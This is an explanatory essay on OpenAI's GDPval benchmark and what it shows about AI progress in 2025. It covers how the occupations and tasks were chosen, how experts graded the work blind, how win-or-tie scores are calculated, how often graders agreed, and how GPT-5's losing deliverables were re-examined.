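# GDPval and Other Tests of AI on Professional Work as Evidence of Progress in 2025

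## The 2025 claim that AI had stalled, and why tests of professional work mattered to it

GDPval is a test of how well AI models do professional work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced it on 25 September 2025 in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). It consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 US occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. The name refers to gross domestic product, because OpenAI picked the occupations from the industries that add most to American GDP. An experienced professional completed each task. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation then compared that work with a model's, without knowing which was which. GDPval measures how often they judge the model's work to be as good as the expert's, or better.

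GDPval came out during an argument over whether AI progress had stalled. OpenAI had released GPT-5 seven weeks earlier, on 7 August, and within days much of the press had concluded that progress was slowing or had stopped. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains pointed to a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a rebuttal in the AI newsletter Obsolete, collected these headlines and described how the idea had reached Washington, where David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was already writing that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

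### Benchmarks, generations and reasoning models

Both sides argued largely from benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon that can't be measured directly. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. A model could do well on the word problems and still reason badly. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how far a score is evidence about the phenomenon.

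A model generation is a major release together with the smaller releases that build on it. OpenAI numbers its generations, and released GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The company decides when to use a new number, and no fixed amount of improvement is required. The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), described developers making minor changes until they have enough of them to "call it a major release". Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o in spring 2024. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, it then offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in early 2025 before launching o3 and o4-mini that April. Anyone who kept up with these releases had therefore already received much of the improvement before GPT-5 came out.

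The models whose names begin with "o" are reasoning models. Unlike earlier chat models, which began their answer at once, a reasoning model first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, and it tends to do better on hard questions when it has more computing power to use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, trace the change to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers. GPT-5 combined both kinds of model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a fast model handled most questions, a reasoning model handled the harder ones, and a router chose between them. Two people who tried GPT-5 in its first week may therefore well have been judging different models.

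### What people meant by a stall

The complaint that got the most attention was that GPT-5 improved too little on the previous generation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in the essay *GPT-5*, written two days after the launch, recalled that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances on their predecessors. He wrote that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month before, and that it was worse on one set of visual puzzles. He was right about the puzzles, known as ARC-AGI-2. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives scores of 9.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 16 per cent for Grok 4. But comparing GPT-5 with a month-old rival is an odd way to measure progress between generations. Obsolete objected that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals released within the last few months, while they remembered GPT-4 in comparison with technology from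 before the generative AI industry existed.

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport proposed an explanation for the claimed stall. On his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved because developers scaled up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by using bigger models and more text. When the returns diminished at some point after GPT-4, developers turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular kinds of task and produces narrower improvements. Bengio and colleagues agree that many of the year's biggest gains came from post-training, but they count the results in mathematics, coding and science as major advances. They also note that the four largest training runs up to then had all produced models published in 2025, so developers were still scaling up. The disagreement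 is mostly about how broad the new gains were, which can't be determined from the training methods used or from one disappointing launch.

Marcus accepted that GPT-5 might be a moderate quantitative improvement. His deeper objection was that it still failed in the same ways as its predecessors, at chess rules and at pictures with labelled parts, because language models generalise poorly beyond the kind of data they were trained on. Years of rising scores would not necessarily change the mind of someone who holds that view.

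A different complaint was that better scores did not make the models more useful at work. Marcus told The New Yorker that he did not hear many companies saying "2025 models are a lot more useful to them than 2024 models". This was one observer's impression, but Wilkins repeated it in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, a piece for Futurism, to support the statement that "the tech really isn't getting better". The same piece cited Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh, whose article for The Conversation (2025) was much milder. He thought GPT-5 might mark a shift towards systems that engineers could understand and control.

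Firmer evidence came from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its *Research Update* (2025), published five days after GPT-5's release, described a test of an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the human maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes, because they lacked documentation or had too few tests. The four that had passed the maintainers' tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, on tasks that took a human 1.3 hours.

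The gap between benchmark scores and usable work is real, and the critics were right to point it out. But the evidence here comes from a small study of one model with basic tools, in projects with unusually high standards. The study also covers a single point in time. METR noted that the trend may matter more than the level at any one time, and suggested that the softer skills could be improving at a similar pace from a lower start.

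The last complaint was economic. In *MIT report*, a Fortune article of 18 August, Estrada (2025) reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, a figure from a group at MIT called NANDA. Technology shares fell the next day. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia lost 3.5 per cent and Palantir nearly 10, and suggested that a warning about a possible bubble from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might have made the drop worse. The figure was always weak evidence that AI had stalled. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, pointed out that the reasons given in the research for the failures had less to do with the technology than the headline implied, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) later criticised the report as opaque and barely scrutinised. Better support for the complaint came in October 2025, when Bengio and colleagues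 found that adoption was broad, and extensive in coding, but headline figures for jobs and wages had changed little.

One of these complaints can be true while another is false. A model could improve enormously in a year without any company making money from it, because nobody had yet reorganized their work around it. Companies could also learn to profit from a model that had not improved.

### Why exam scores could not settle it

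The New Scientist article was based on a comparison of benchmark gains. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the New Scientist reporter named two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86, while GPT-5 added only a few points more. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 67 and GPT-5 scored 93.4.

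A benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on MMLU, which left 14 points, so the next model could not repeat GPT-4's 42-point gain. On HumanEval, GPT-5's improvement is larger than GPT-4's when measured by errors instead of correct answers. GPT-4 cut the share of failed problems from 100 per cent to 33, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it from 33 to 6.6, a factor of five. The research group Epoch AI found that, before GPT-5's release, models were already scoring near the maximum on most benchmarks where GPT-3 had achieved a non-trivial score.

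*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to permit. When the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the paper uses the term stagnation. Only stagnation might mean that AI has stalled, because a saturated benchmark has too little room left to measure further improvement.

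Akhtar and colleagues measure the bunching by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, their index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards zero as they spread out. They count an index of 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, as high saturation, and 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks reached it. The exact count deserves some caution because it depends on how they adjust for test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. When they used the full number, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same band, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed.

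Exam scores have a second weakness, which is that they can make models look more capable than they are. Benchmark questions circulate online, and developers train models on text from the internet. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student sitting an exam after receiving the question paper. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which reasoning models' performance fell by as much as 65 per cent when researchers rephrased the questions. Scores on public exams therefore could not settle whether the models were useful, or whether small gains near the maximum score meant that progress had slowed.

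Even a new exam on which models still had much room to improve would not have settled the argument about work, because so few benchmarks contain work tasks. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, and that four in five relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer. A care plan or a sales presentation has no single correct answer to match. Exams also simplify the problems they set. When a mathematics competition forbids calculators, the setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score there is a poor guide to how well it will handle the numbers in a real set of accounts.

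Some measures still had room for improvement, and they are strong evidence against the idea that gains between models had shrunk. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software, Obsolete reported 2.8 per cent for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 65 per cent for GPT-5. METR also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, this grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, over 34 months, and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over 29 months. These figures imply that the time horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second.

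This evidence shows no slowdown. But nearly all of it comes from software, where training that rewards correct answers works best because a computer can check them. The evidence therefore doesn't count against Newport's suspicion that the gains were narrow.

### Paid work as the yardstick

The obvious way to test whether models had improved at the things people are paid to do was to have them do those things. OpenAI had been moving this way for some time, from MMLU through tests of bug-fixing to SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs with real prices. It also had commercial reasons, since *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) had presented its model as a step towards "placing intelligence at the center of every business", while critics were saying that businesses had noticed nothing. Tejal Patwardhan, who led the research, told Axios in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at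 office work* that OpenAI could at last measure its models in the real world, "not just on academic tests".

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that economists usually look for the effects of AI in adoption rates, usage data and growth figures, all of which lag behind what the technology can do. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. Testing models directly on work products gives earlier evidence of what they can do.

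Using human judges also makes it harder for models to reach the test's maximum score, because a grader can prefer one report to another for its structure or relevance, without an answer key. Once models beat the human experts nearly every time, Patwardhan and colleagues propose comparing them with a stronger model instead. The test would remain useful for ranking models, but the new scores would be on a different scale and could not be joined to the old ones in a single trend line without further work.

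Readers had reason to be wary because OpenAI was grading its own models. But it published the prompts and files for the 220 graded tasks, and a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored highest in the first round.

GDPval bears most directly on the complaint that newer models were no better at work than older ones. OpenAI gave GPT-4o (spring 2024) and GPT-5 (summer 2025) the same tasks, drawn from dozens of occupations besides programming. Professionals rated GPT-5's work far higher, which is evidence of improvement during the period when progress had supposedly stopped. The first round included neither GPT-3 nor the original GPT-4, so nobody can use it to compare the size of the 2025 leap with that of 2023.

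GDPval cannot address the missing economic effects. Each task comes with its full context, and the model gets one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, a firm's proprietary software or communication between people. A company's pilot project can fail because of any of these even when the model's draft is good.

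## How GDPval chose occupations and wrote its tasks

To test models on paid work beyond software, OpenAI chose sectors of the economy and then occupations within each sector. It then hired people from those occupations to write tasks based on their own jobs.

### From sectors to occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues chose every sector that contributed more than 5 per cent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified, from real estate (13.8 per cent) and government (11.3) down to wholesale trade (5.8) and information (5.4), which includes film, publishing and broadcasting. Together they make up about three-quarters of GDP. Construction, transport, hotels and restaurants, and education are not among the nine, and the final list of 44 occupations has no teachers. Patwardhan and colleagues explain in the revised version of their paper that they stopped at nine sectors because of cost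 and plan to add more.

Within each sector, GDPval ranked occupations by total wages, which is roughly the number of workers multiplied by average pay, and kept the top five that were mostly "digital". This ranking favours large occupations over well-paid ones. Customer service representatives are on the list because together they earn $124 billion a year, more than twice the total for people who sell securities. Retail trade has only four occupations on the list, so the total is 44, not 45.

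GDPval assigned each occupation to the one sector that employs the most people in that occupation. General and operations managers and private detectives therefore count as retail trade, even though the managers work in every kind of company. A GDPval score for retail averages these two groups with pharmacists and shop supervisors, so it is a poor guide to how well AI does the work of a shop.

### What counted as digital

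To decide which occupations were digital, the researchers used O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes American occupations. For most occupations it lists the tasks involved, with survey ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is. It also describes jobs in broader terms that apply to many occupations, including 41 general work activities such as getting information and working with computers.

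Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o each task and its occupation's name, and told it to answer 0 if the task was primarily manual or physical and 1 if it was primarily digital or knowledge work. To weight the answers, they divided each task's three survey ratings by their maximum values and took the average. A task's weight, w, is its average divided by the sum of the averages for all the occupation's tasks, so the weights add up to 1. If d is GPT-4o's answer for a task, the occupation's digital score is the sum of w × d over all its tasks. An occupation needed a score of at least 60 per cent to qualify.

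Counter and rental clerks only just passed. O\*NET lists 16 tasks for them, each with a weight between about 5 and 7 per cent. GPT-4o classified tasks such as computing charges, explaining rental fees and answering the telephone as digital, and tasks such as greeting customers, inspecting rental items and preparing goods for display as physical. The digital tasks add up to 64 per cent. If GPT-4o had classified answering the telephone as physical, the score would have been 57 per cent and GDPval would have excluded the occupation.

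"Digital" is a loose word for what this score measures. GPT-4o had to classify each task as either manual or digital, even if the task consisted of talking to someone. Registered nurses scored 81 per cent, although few people would describe nursing as a job done mostly on a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues checked the scores against an older framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and found that occupations with higher digital scores involve more non-routine thinking and less manual work. This is good evidence that the score identifies work that isn't manual, but not that people do the work on a computer. OpenAI's announcement described the occupations better, as "predominantly knowledge work".

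At the next stage, OpenAI screened the tasks themselves and kept only those that people would do mainly on a computer. This second filter removes much of the work in an occupation like nursing, so GDPval's nursing tasks may include writing a care plan but never treating a patient.

### The people who wrote and reviewed the tasks

OpenAI recruited experts through LinkedIn advertisements and by approaching people directly. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10 per cent of them. Those accepted had an average of 14 years of experience, and their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the US Postal Service. Each occupation had at least five experts. OpenAI paid the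 experts at least $40 an hour, and most of them were in the United States, Britain or Canada.

These people are probably better at their jobs than most of their colleagues, so a model that ties with them has met a fairly high standard. The researchers similarly note that the median wages they use to price each task probably understate what such experienced people would charge.

Each writer first completed a practice task and revised it until an experienced reviewer approved it. Once a writer submitted a real task, OpenAI's models screened it and flagged anything that did not fit the occupation, was not computer work or looked as if it would take only five minutes. The writers could ignore these flags. Human reviewers then took over:

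- A generalist checked that the task met the project's basic requirements.
- Someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative, and whether another member of the occupation could complete it with the material provided.
- A final reviewer sent comments back to the writer until the task was good enough.

Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. This is much more checking than most benchmarks get, and it should have caught most unclear or impossible requests. It was less likely to catch a shared bias about what the job consists of, because most of the reviewers were task writers whom OpenAI had promoted.

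GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation. Five from each occupation make up the gold subset, which is public and was used to calculate the published scores.

### An audit task, from request to deliverable

Every task has a request and a deliverable, and about two-thirds also have reference files. In one of the accounting tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues made public, the model acts as an auditor checking a bank's reported figures on its exposure to financial crime.

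The reference file is a spreadsheet named "Population". Each row gives the value of one metric for one part of the bank in the second and third quarters of 2024. The first row, for example, shows that an Australian investment business had 23 clients in the second quarter and 22 in the third. The task is to choose a sample of the rows for the auditor to test for accuracy.

The model must work out how many rows to test for a confidence level of 90 per cent and a tolerable error rate of 10 per cent, calculate each row's change between quarters, and mark the rows to test. The sample should include metrics that changed by more than 20 per cent, especially those that changed the most, as well as five business units that have had problems in the past and two higher-risk metrics. It should also include some rows with a value of zero in both quarters, some from the Cayman Islands, Pakistan and the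 United Arab Emirates, and some from every division of the bank.

The arithmetic is simple, but the task contains traps. The request refers to "Q2 and Q3 data (columns H and I)", but the spreadsheet has the third quarter in column H and the second in column I. A model that relied on the wording would report every rise as a fall. Rows with zero in both quarters have no percentage change, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

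At least two sample sizes are defensible. If 10 per cent of the rows are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n rows contains no errors is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 10 per cent when n is 22. An auditor who expects to find no errors could test 22 rows. The standard survey formula for estimating a proportion gives 1.645² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1², or 68 rows. A grader with an answer key would have to mark one of these answers wrong, but a professional reading the work can accept either if the reasoning is sound.

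The deliverable is a new spreadsheet with two tabs. The first contains the selected sample, copied from the original, with the change between quarters in column J and a "1" in column K for each row to be tested. The second shows how the auditor arrived at the sample size.

Other tasks require different kinds of work. One is to write a PDF proposing in-ear monitoring equipment for two touring singers on a budget of $3,000. It has no reference files, so the model has to find suitable products and prices online. In another, which Patwardhan and colleagues chose for their conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to making reservations. The reference files contain the steps and screenshots, so the remaining work is mostly organisation and design.

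### How long the tasks take

The task writers estimated how long each task would take, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the estimates. Patwardhan and colleagues then multiplied the hours by the occupation's median hourly wage to get each task's dollar value.

| | Lowest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, gold subset | 0.5 | 2.38 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 9.49 |
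| Hours, full set | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 605 | 8.63 |
| Value, gold subset | $12.59 | $93.72 | $174.81 | $386.03 | $4,114.20 | $398.46 |
| Value, full set | $8.53 | $70.70 | $147.31 | $354.12 | $32,028.70 | $391.44 |

A few very long tasks pull up GDPval's averages, including the commonly quoted seven hours per task. Half of the tasks in the gold subset take five hours or less, and a quarter take less than two and a half. Three-quarters of the tasks are worth less than the mean of $398. The longest task in the full set would take one person about 15 weeks of full-time work. GDPval's usual score counts every task equally, whether it takes half an hour or 100 hours.

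The average time and dollar value of a task are uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues give the mean time for the gold subset as 9.49 hours in their summary of the tasks, but as 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in their analysis of costs. The corresponding dollar values are $398 and $361. The first mean is 41 per cent higher than the second in hours but only 10 per cent higher in dollars, so a single correction to all the times can't explain the gap. The two figures may come from different versions of the subset, since the researchers mention using an earlier version for another experiment. The discrepancy affects estimates of the hours a model could save, but not how often a model wins. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded working times for the same 220 tasks. These times are a better basis for such estimates.

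### How representative the tasks are

The experts who reviewed the tasks thought they were realistic, giving the gold subset an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness. Graders judged 89 per cent of the tasks to be well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. They rated 8 per cent as underspecified and 3 per cent as overspecified. These results are encouraging, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that people at work often have to find out what the task is. GPT-5 also did worse when they shortened the requests.

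Rating tasks one at a time doesn't show whether five of them together represent a job fairly. People in the same occupation may also disagree about what their work typically involves. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation work, which the director of a summer camp might think of as managing activities and renting out equipment, while someone at a city community centre might spend far more time on scheduling and paperwork. GDPval's tasks are the ones experienced people considered typical, after two filters had removed most of the physical work, and not a random sample from a record of how people spend their working hours.

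GDPval's coverage of the work listed in O\*NET depends on how finely that work is divided. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, the gold subset involves 26 of the 41 general work activities (63 per cent) and 25 of 35 skills, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks (14 per cent). Broad categories such as getting information are easy to cover because they are part of almost any office job, whereas only an accountant is likely to do a specific task such as preparing adjusting journal entries.

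The 14 per cent probably applies only to GDPval's own occupations. The researchers give 1,470 as the total number of tasks in O\*NET, but Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, counted 5,806 task descriptions that involve using a computer. If the 1,470 tasks cover only the 44 occupations, each occupation has about 33 O\*NET tasks on average, and the gold subset includes about five of them.

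But this coverage is wide compared with that of other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to O\*NET's categories, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed with about 90 per cent of the matches. GDPval's public tasks cover 58.5 per cent of the work activities (24 of 41, close to OpenAI's own count) and 47.8 per cent of the broad fields of work (11 of 23). No other benchmark covered more on either measure. SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, covered 17.1 and 13.0 per cent respectively.

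This breadth matters to the argument about whether progress stalled. Only 1.4 per cent of the benchmark tasks that Wang and colleagues examined involved management, and 0.3 per cent involved legal work. GDPval includes lawyers and seven kinds of manager, and software developers account for just five of its 220 graded tasks. If models had improved only on those five tasks, their scores could have risen by little more than two percentage points. Better programming may also have helped with other tasks, because models often build spreadsheets and slides by writing code, but the gains would then have extended beyond programming.

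### What GDP has to do with it

The researchers used GDP only to choose which sectors to include. They then chose occupations by wages, whereas GDP also includes profits and rents. Real estate has the largest share of GDP among the nine sectors, partly because so much of its output is rent on buildings. But its five occupations in GDPval earn only $62 billion a year in total, compared with $741 billion for the five in professional services.

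GDPval then gave every occupation the same number of tasks, whatever its size. Concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much toward the score as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. The real estate and information sectors together account for 23 per cent of the tasks but only about 3 per cent of the wages.

Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP, and the tasks include only work that someone can do on a computer and hand over as a file. A score of 50 per cent therefore does not mean that a model can do half the work in the American economy, or even half the work in these occupations. Other researchers can improve the balance by weighting the occupations, as Zeinali and colleagues do using each sector's share of GDP and each occupation's share of employment within its sector. But weighting cannot account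 for occupations missing from the sample, such as teaching and building.

OpenAI's reasons for the selection are sensible. It had a limited budget and concentrated on occupations where it expected AI to affect productivity most. It describes the 60 per cent threshold as a starting point. But OpenAI selected the work partly because AI seemed likely to be good at it, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for work in general. Patwardhan and colleagues were more careful in the abstract of the version they published at the ICLR 2026 conference, which refers to "knowledge-work tasks" where the original had "tasks".

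The selection is less of a problem for comparing one model with another. GPT-4o and GPT-5 attempted the same 220 tasks, so an easy or unbalanced sample can't by itself explain why the newer model did better. The sample could still exaggerate the pace of overall AI progress if models are improving faster at this kind of work than at the work GDPval leaves out.

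## How graders compared the work and what a score means

A GDPval score summarises the preferences of professionals who compared the models' deliverables with those made by experts. The meaning of a rise in the score depends on what these graders noticed and how much they agreed with each other.

### The blind comparison

OpenAI hired additional professionals, with the same minimum experience as the task writers, to grade the work. Each grader received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task.

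A model produces different output each time it is given the same request, so the researchers ran each model three times on every task. Three people graded each result, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour each, grading one model takes about one person's working year, and the first round covered seven models.

Nine verdicts on one task provide less evidence than nine verdicts on different tasks, because they all involve the same human deliverable. If the expert forgot to include a table, the model could win all nine comparisons because of that one mistake.

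### From verdicts to a score

A comparison is a win if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, a loss if the grader prefers the expert's, and a tie if the grader thinks they are equally good. Suppose three graders reach these (invented) verdicts on a model's three attempts at a task:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | Win | Win | Tie |
| Attempt B | Loss | Loss | Loss |
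| Attempt C | Win | Tie | Loss |

The model has three wins, two ties and four losses. It won 3/9 of the comparisons, or 33 per cent, and won or tied 5/9, or 56 per cent. If a tie counts as half a win, its score is 4/9, or 44 per cent.

OpenAI's headline score is usually the share of comparisons that the model won or tied. Someone who saw only the 56 per cent might think this model beat the expert more often than not, when it won three times and lost four. Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval results, shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option, so two charts of the same model can differ by the entire share of ties.

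Ties also raise the win-or-tie rate at which a model equals the experts. A model exactly as good as they are should win as often as it loses, so if t is the share of ties, it wins (1 − t)/2 of its comparisons and wins or ties (1 + t)/2. With 10 per cent ties, parity is at 55 per cent, so a model that wins or ties 50 per cent of its comparisons is still slightly behind.

The score is also a share of comparisons, not of tasks. In the original version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that graders had rated 47.6 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the expert's, but wrote that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks". They changed this to "just under half" in the revised version.

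### How often graders agreed

To measure inter-rater agreement, the researchers gave a win the value 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. If two graders of the same deliverable give verdicts H1 and H2, their agreement is

1 − |H1 − H2|

The agreement score for a pair of graders is 1 when their verdicts match, 0.5 when only one calls a tie, and 0 when one prefers the model's work and the other prefers the expert's. The researchers averaged these scores over every pair of graders for a deliverable, then over all deliverables. In the invented example, the pairs for attempt A score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. Attempt B averages 1 and attempt C averages 0.33, so overall agreement is 67 per cent.

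The graders agreed 71 per cent of the time, but some agreement would occur by chance. If a model has 40 per cent wins, 10 per cent ties and 50 per cent losses, two graders who assign verdicts at random in those proportions will give the same verdict with probability 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.5², or 0.42. Exactly one of them will call a tie with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, which counts as half agreement and adds 0.09. Their expected agreement is therefore 51 per cent. The real graders scored about 20 points higher, which is roughly 40 per cent of the 49 points between chance and perfect agreement.

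The chance level depends on how lopsided the results are. For a weak model with 10 per cent wins, 5 per cent ties and 85 per cent losses, two graders choosing at random in those proportions would agree 78 per cent of the time, because both would usually choose the expert. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, and explained that their work is easier to tell apart from an expert's. That is plausible, but some of the difference comes from the higher chance level. The weaker models also raise the overall average, so the 40 per cent above is probably slightly too high.

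Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for agreement by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues considered these less suitable because GDPval's verdicts are ordered, with a tie halfway between a win and a loss. But weighted kappa handles ordered verdicts, and it would have been more informative than the raw 71 per cent.

The scores are still useful. Random disagreement between graders largely averages out over 1,980 comparisons, although it pulls scores towards the middle and limits how high even an excellent model can score. A bias that graders share is a bigger problem, because hiring more graders does not remove it.

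### How the blinding leaked

OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may sometimes have guessed which model produced a deliverable. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Graders can be biased if they recognise which deliverable came from a machine, even if they can't identify the model. There were other clues to this. For example, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Anyone who graded several tasks could have learned such signs, especially when ranking more than two deliverables at once.

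The direction of any bias is hard to predict, because some graders may mark down work they believe a machine did, while others may be impressed that a machine could do it. Asking each grader to guess which deliverable was the expert's would have shown how often the blinding failed.

A constant bias would affect every model's score but would matter less to the trend. The bias may change over time, though. If graders penalise work that looks machine-made, and newer models write in a less recognisable style, some of the rise in scores comes from that change in style. GDPval's published results don't show how large this effect is. I expect it to be small compared with the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5, because many of the faults graders described were failures to deliver what the request asked for.

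### File types and the influence of layout

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results for every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led, though with a low win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues take Claude's lead on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides as a sign of better visual design. They caution that tasks with plain-text answers tend to come from different occupations, so file type may not explain the difference.

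The researchers also used a model to sort the graders' written explanations by the fault they described. The table combines their detailed categories and gives each total as a percentage of all samples from the model being graded.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Missing content or wrong format | 8.5 | 10.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
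| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

These categories account for less than a fifth of the samples from Claude and GPT-5, though both models lost more than half of their comparisons. Presumably the model's work often had no one fault, and the expert's was just better. The table also casts doubt on the paper's summary of the two models. The original version praised GPT-5 for accuracy. The revised version praises it particularly for following instructions, but Claude has the lower total for missing content and wrong formats.

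Graders reported surprisingly few factual errors, at 2 to 3 per cent. The models may have made few, but graders may also have missed some, because a broken slide is obvious while finding a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet means checking the calculation. If graders catch poor presentation more reliably than factual errors, GDPval scores give too much weight to polish.

One of OpenAI's experiments gives this suspicion some support. The researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and the win rate rose by five percentage points, although the model's professional knowledge was unchanged. But the new instructions also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct, and the researchers had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best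 of four attempts, so better layout probably explains only part of the improvement in win rate.

There is a good case for rewarding layout. A sales presentation with overlapping text isn't finished, and a manager would send it back or have to fix it. People who have done the job for years are well placed to judge how much poor layout matters compared with thin analysis, and nothing suggests that they ignore accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a guide to the tests run by a firm that compares AI models, describes studies by the legal AI company Harvey. When experts compared two otherwise comprehensive answers, invented facts in one were a primary reason to prefer the other. Harvey ran these studies itself and they covered only legal work, but they suggest that good layout alone doesn't satisfy experts.

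So layout belongs in the score, but a single verdict combines it with everything else. Judges in AA-Briefcase, a newer test from Artificial Analysis, compare the quality of the analysis and of the presentation separately. If GDPval's graders had done the same, their verdicts would have shown how much of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o was in the substance of the work.

### A second look at GPT-5's losses

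A loss means only that the grader preferred the expert's work. To find out how bad the losing work was, the researchers took a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts in the same occupations to put each deliverable into one of four groups:

- **Catastrophic** (about 3 per cent): harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.
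- **Bad** (about 26 per cent): unfit for use but not dangerous, such as an irrelevant or incoherent answer.
- **Acceptable but subpar** (about 48 per cent): usable, but weaker than the expert's, perhaps because it lacked helpful detail.
- **Model better** (about 23 per cent): the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the catastrophic and bad groups together make up roughly 29 per cent, and the figures of 26 and 48 per cent come from subtraction.

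Nearly half of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost their comparisons were still good enough to use as they were. The headline score therefore understates how often a model's work is usable.

The score is a lenient measure of risk, however, because a dangerous mistake lowers it no more than a missing detail does. GPT-5 lost roughly six comparisons in ten. If the re-examined losses were typical, about 17 per cent of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including the nearly 2 per cent that were catastrophic. A later model could score considerably higher by improving acceptable work, yet still make dangerous mistakes just as often.

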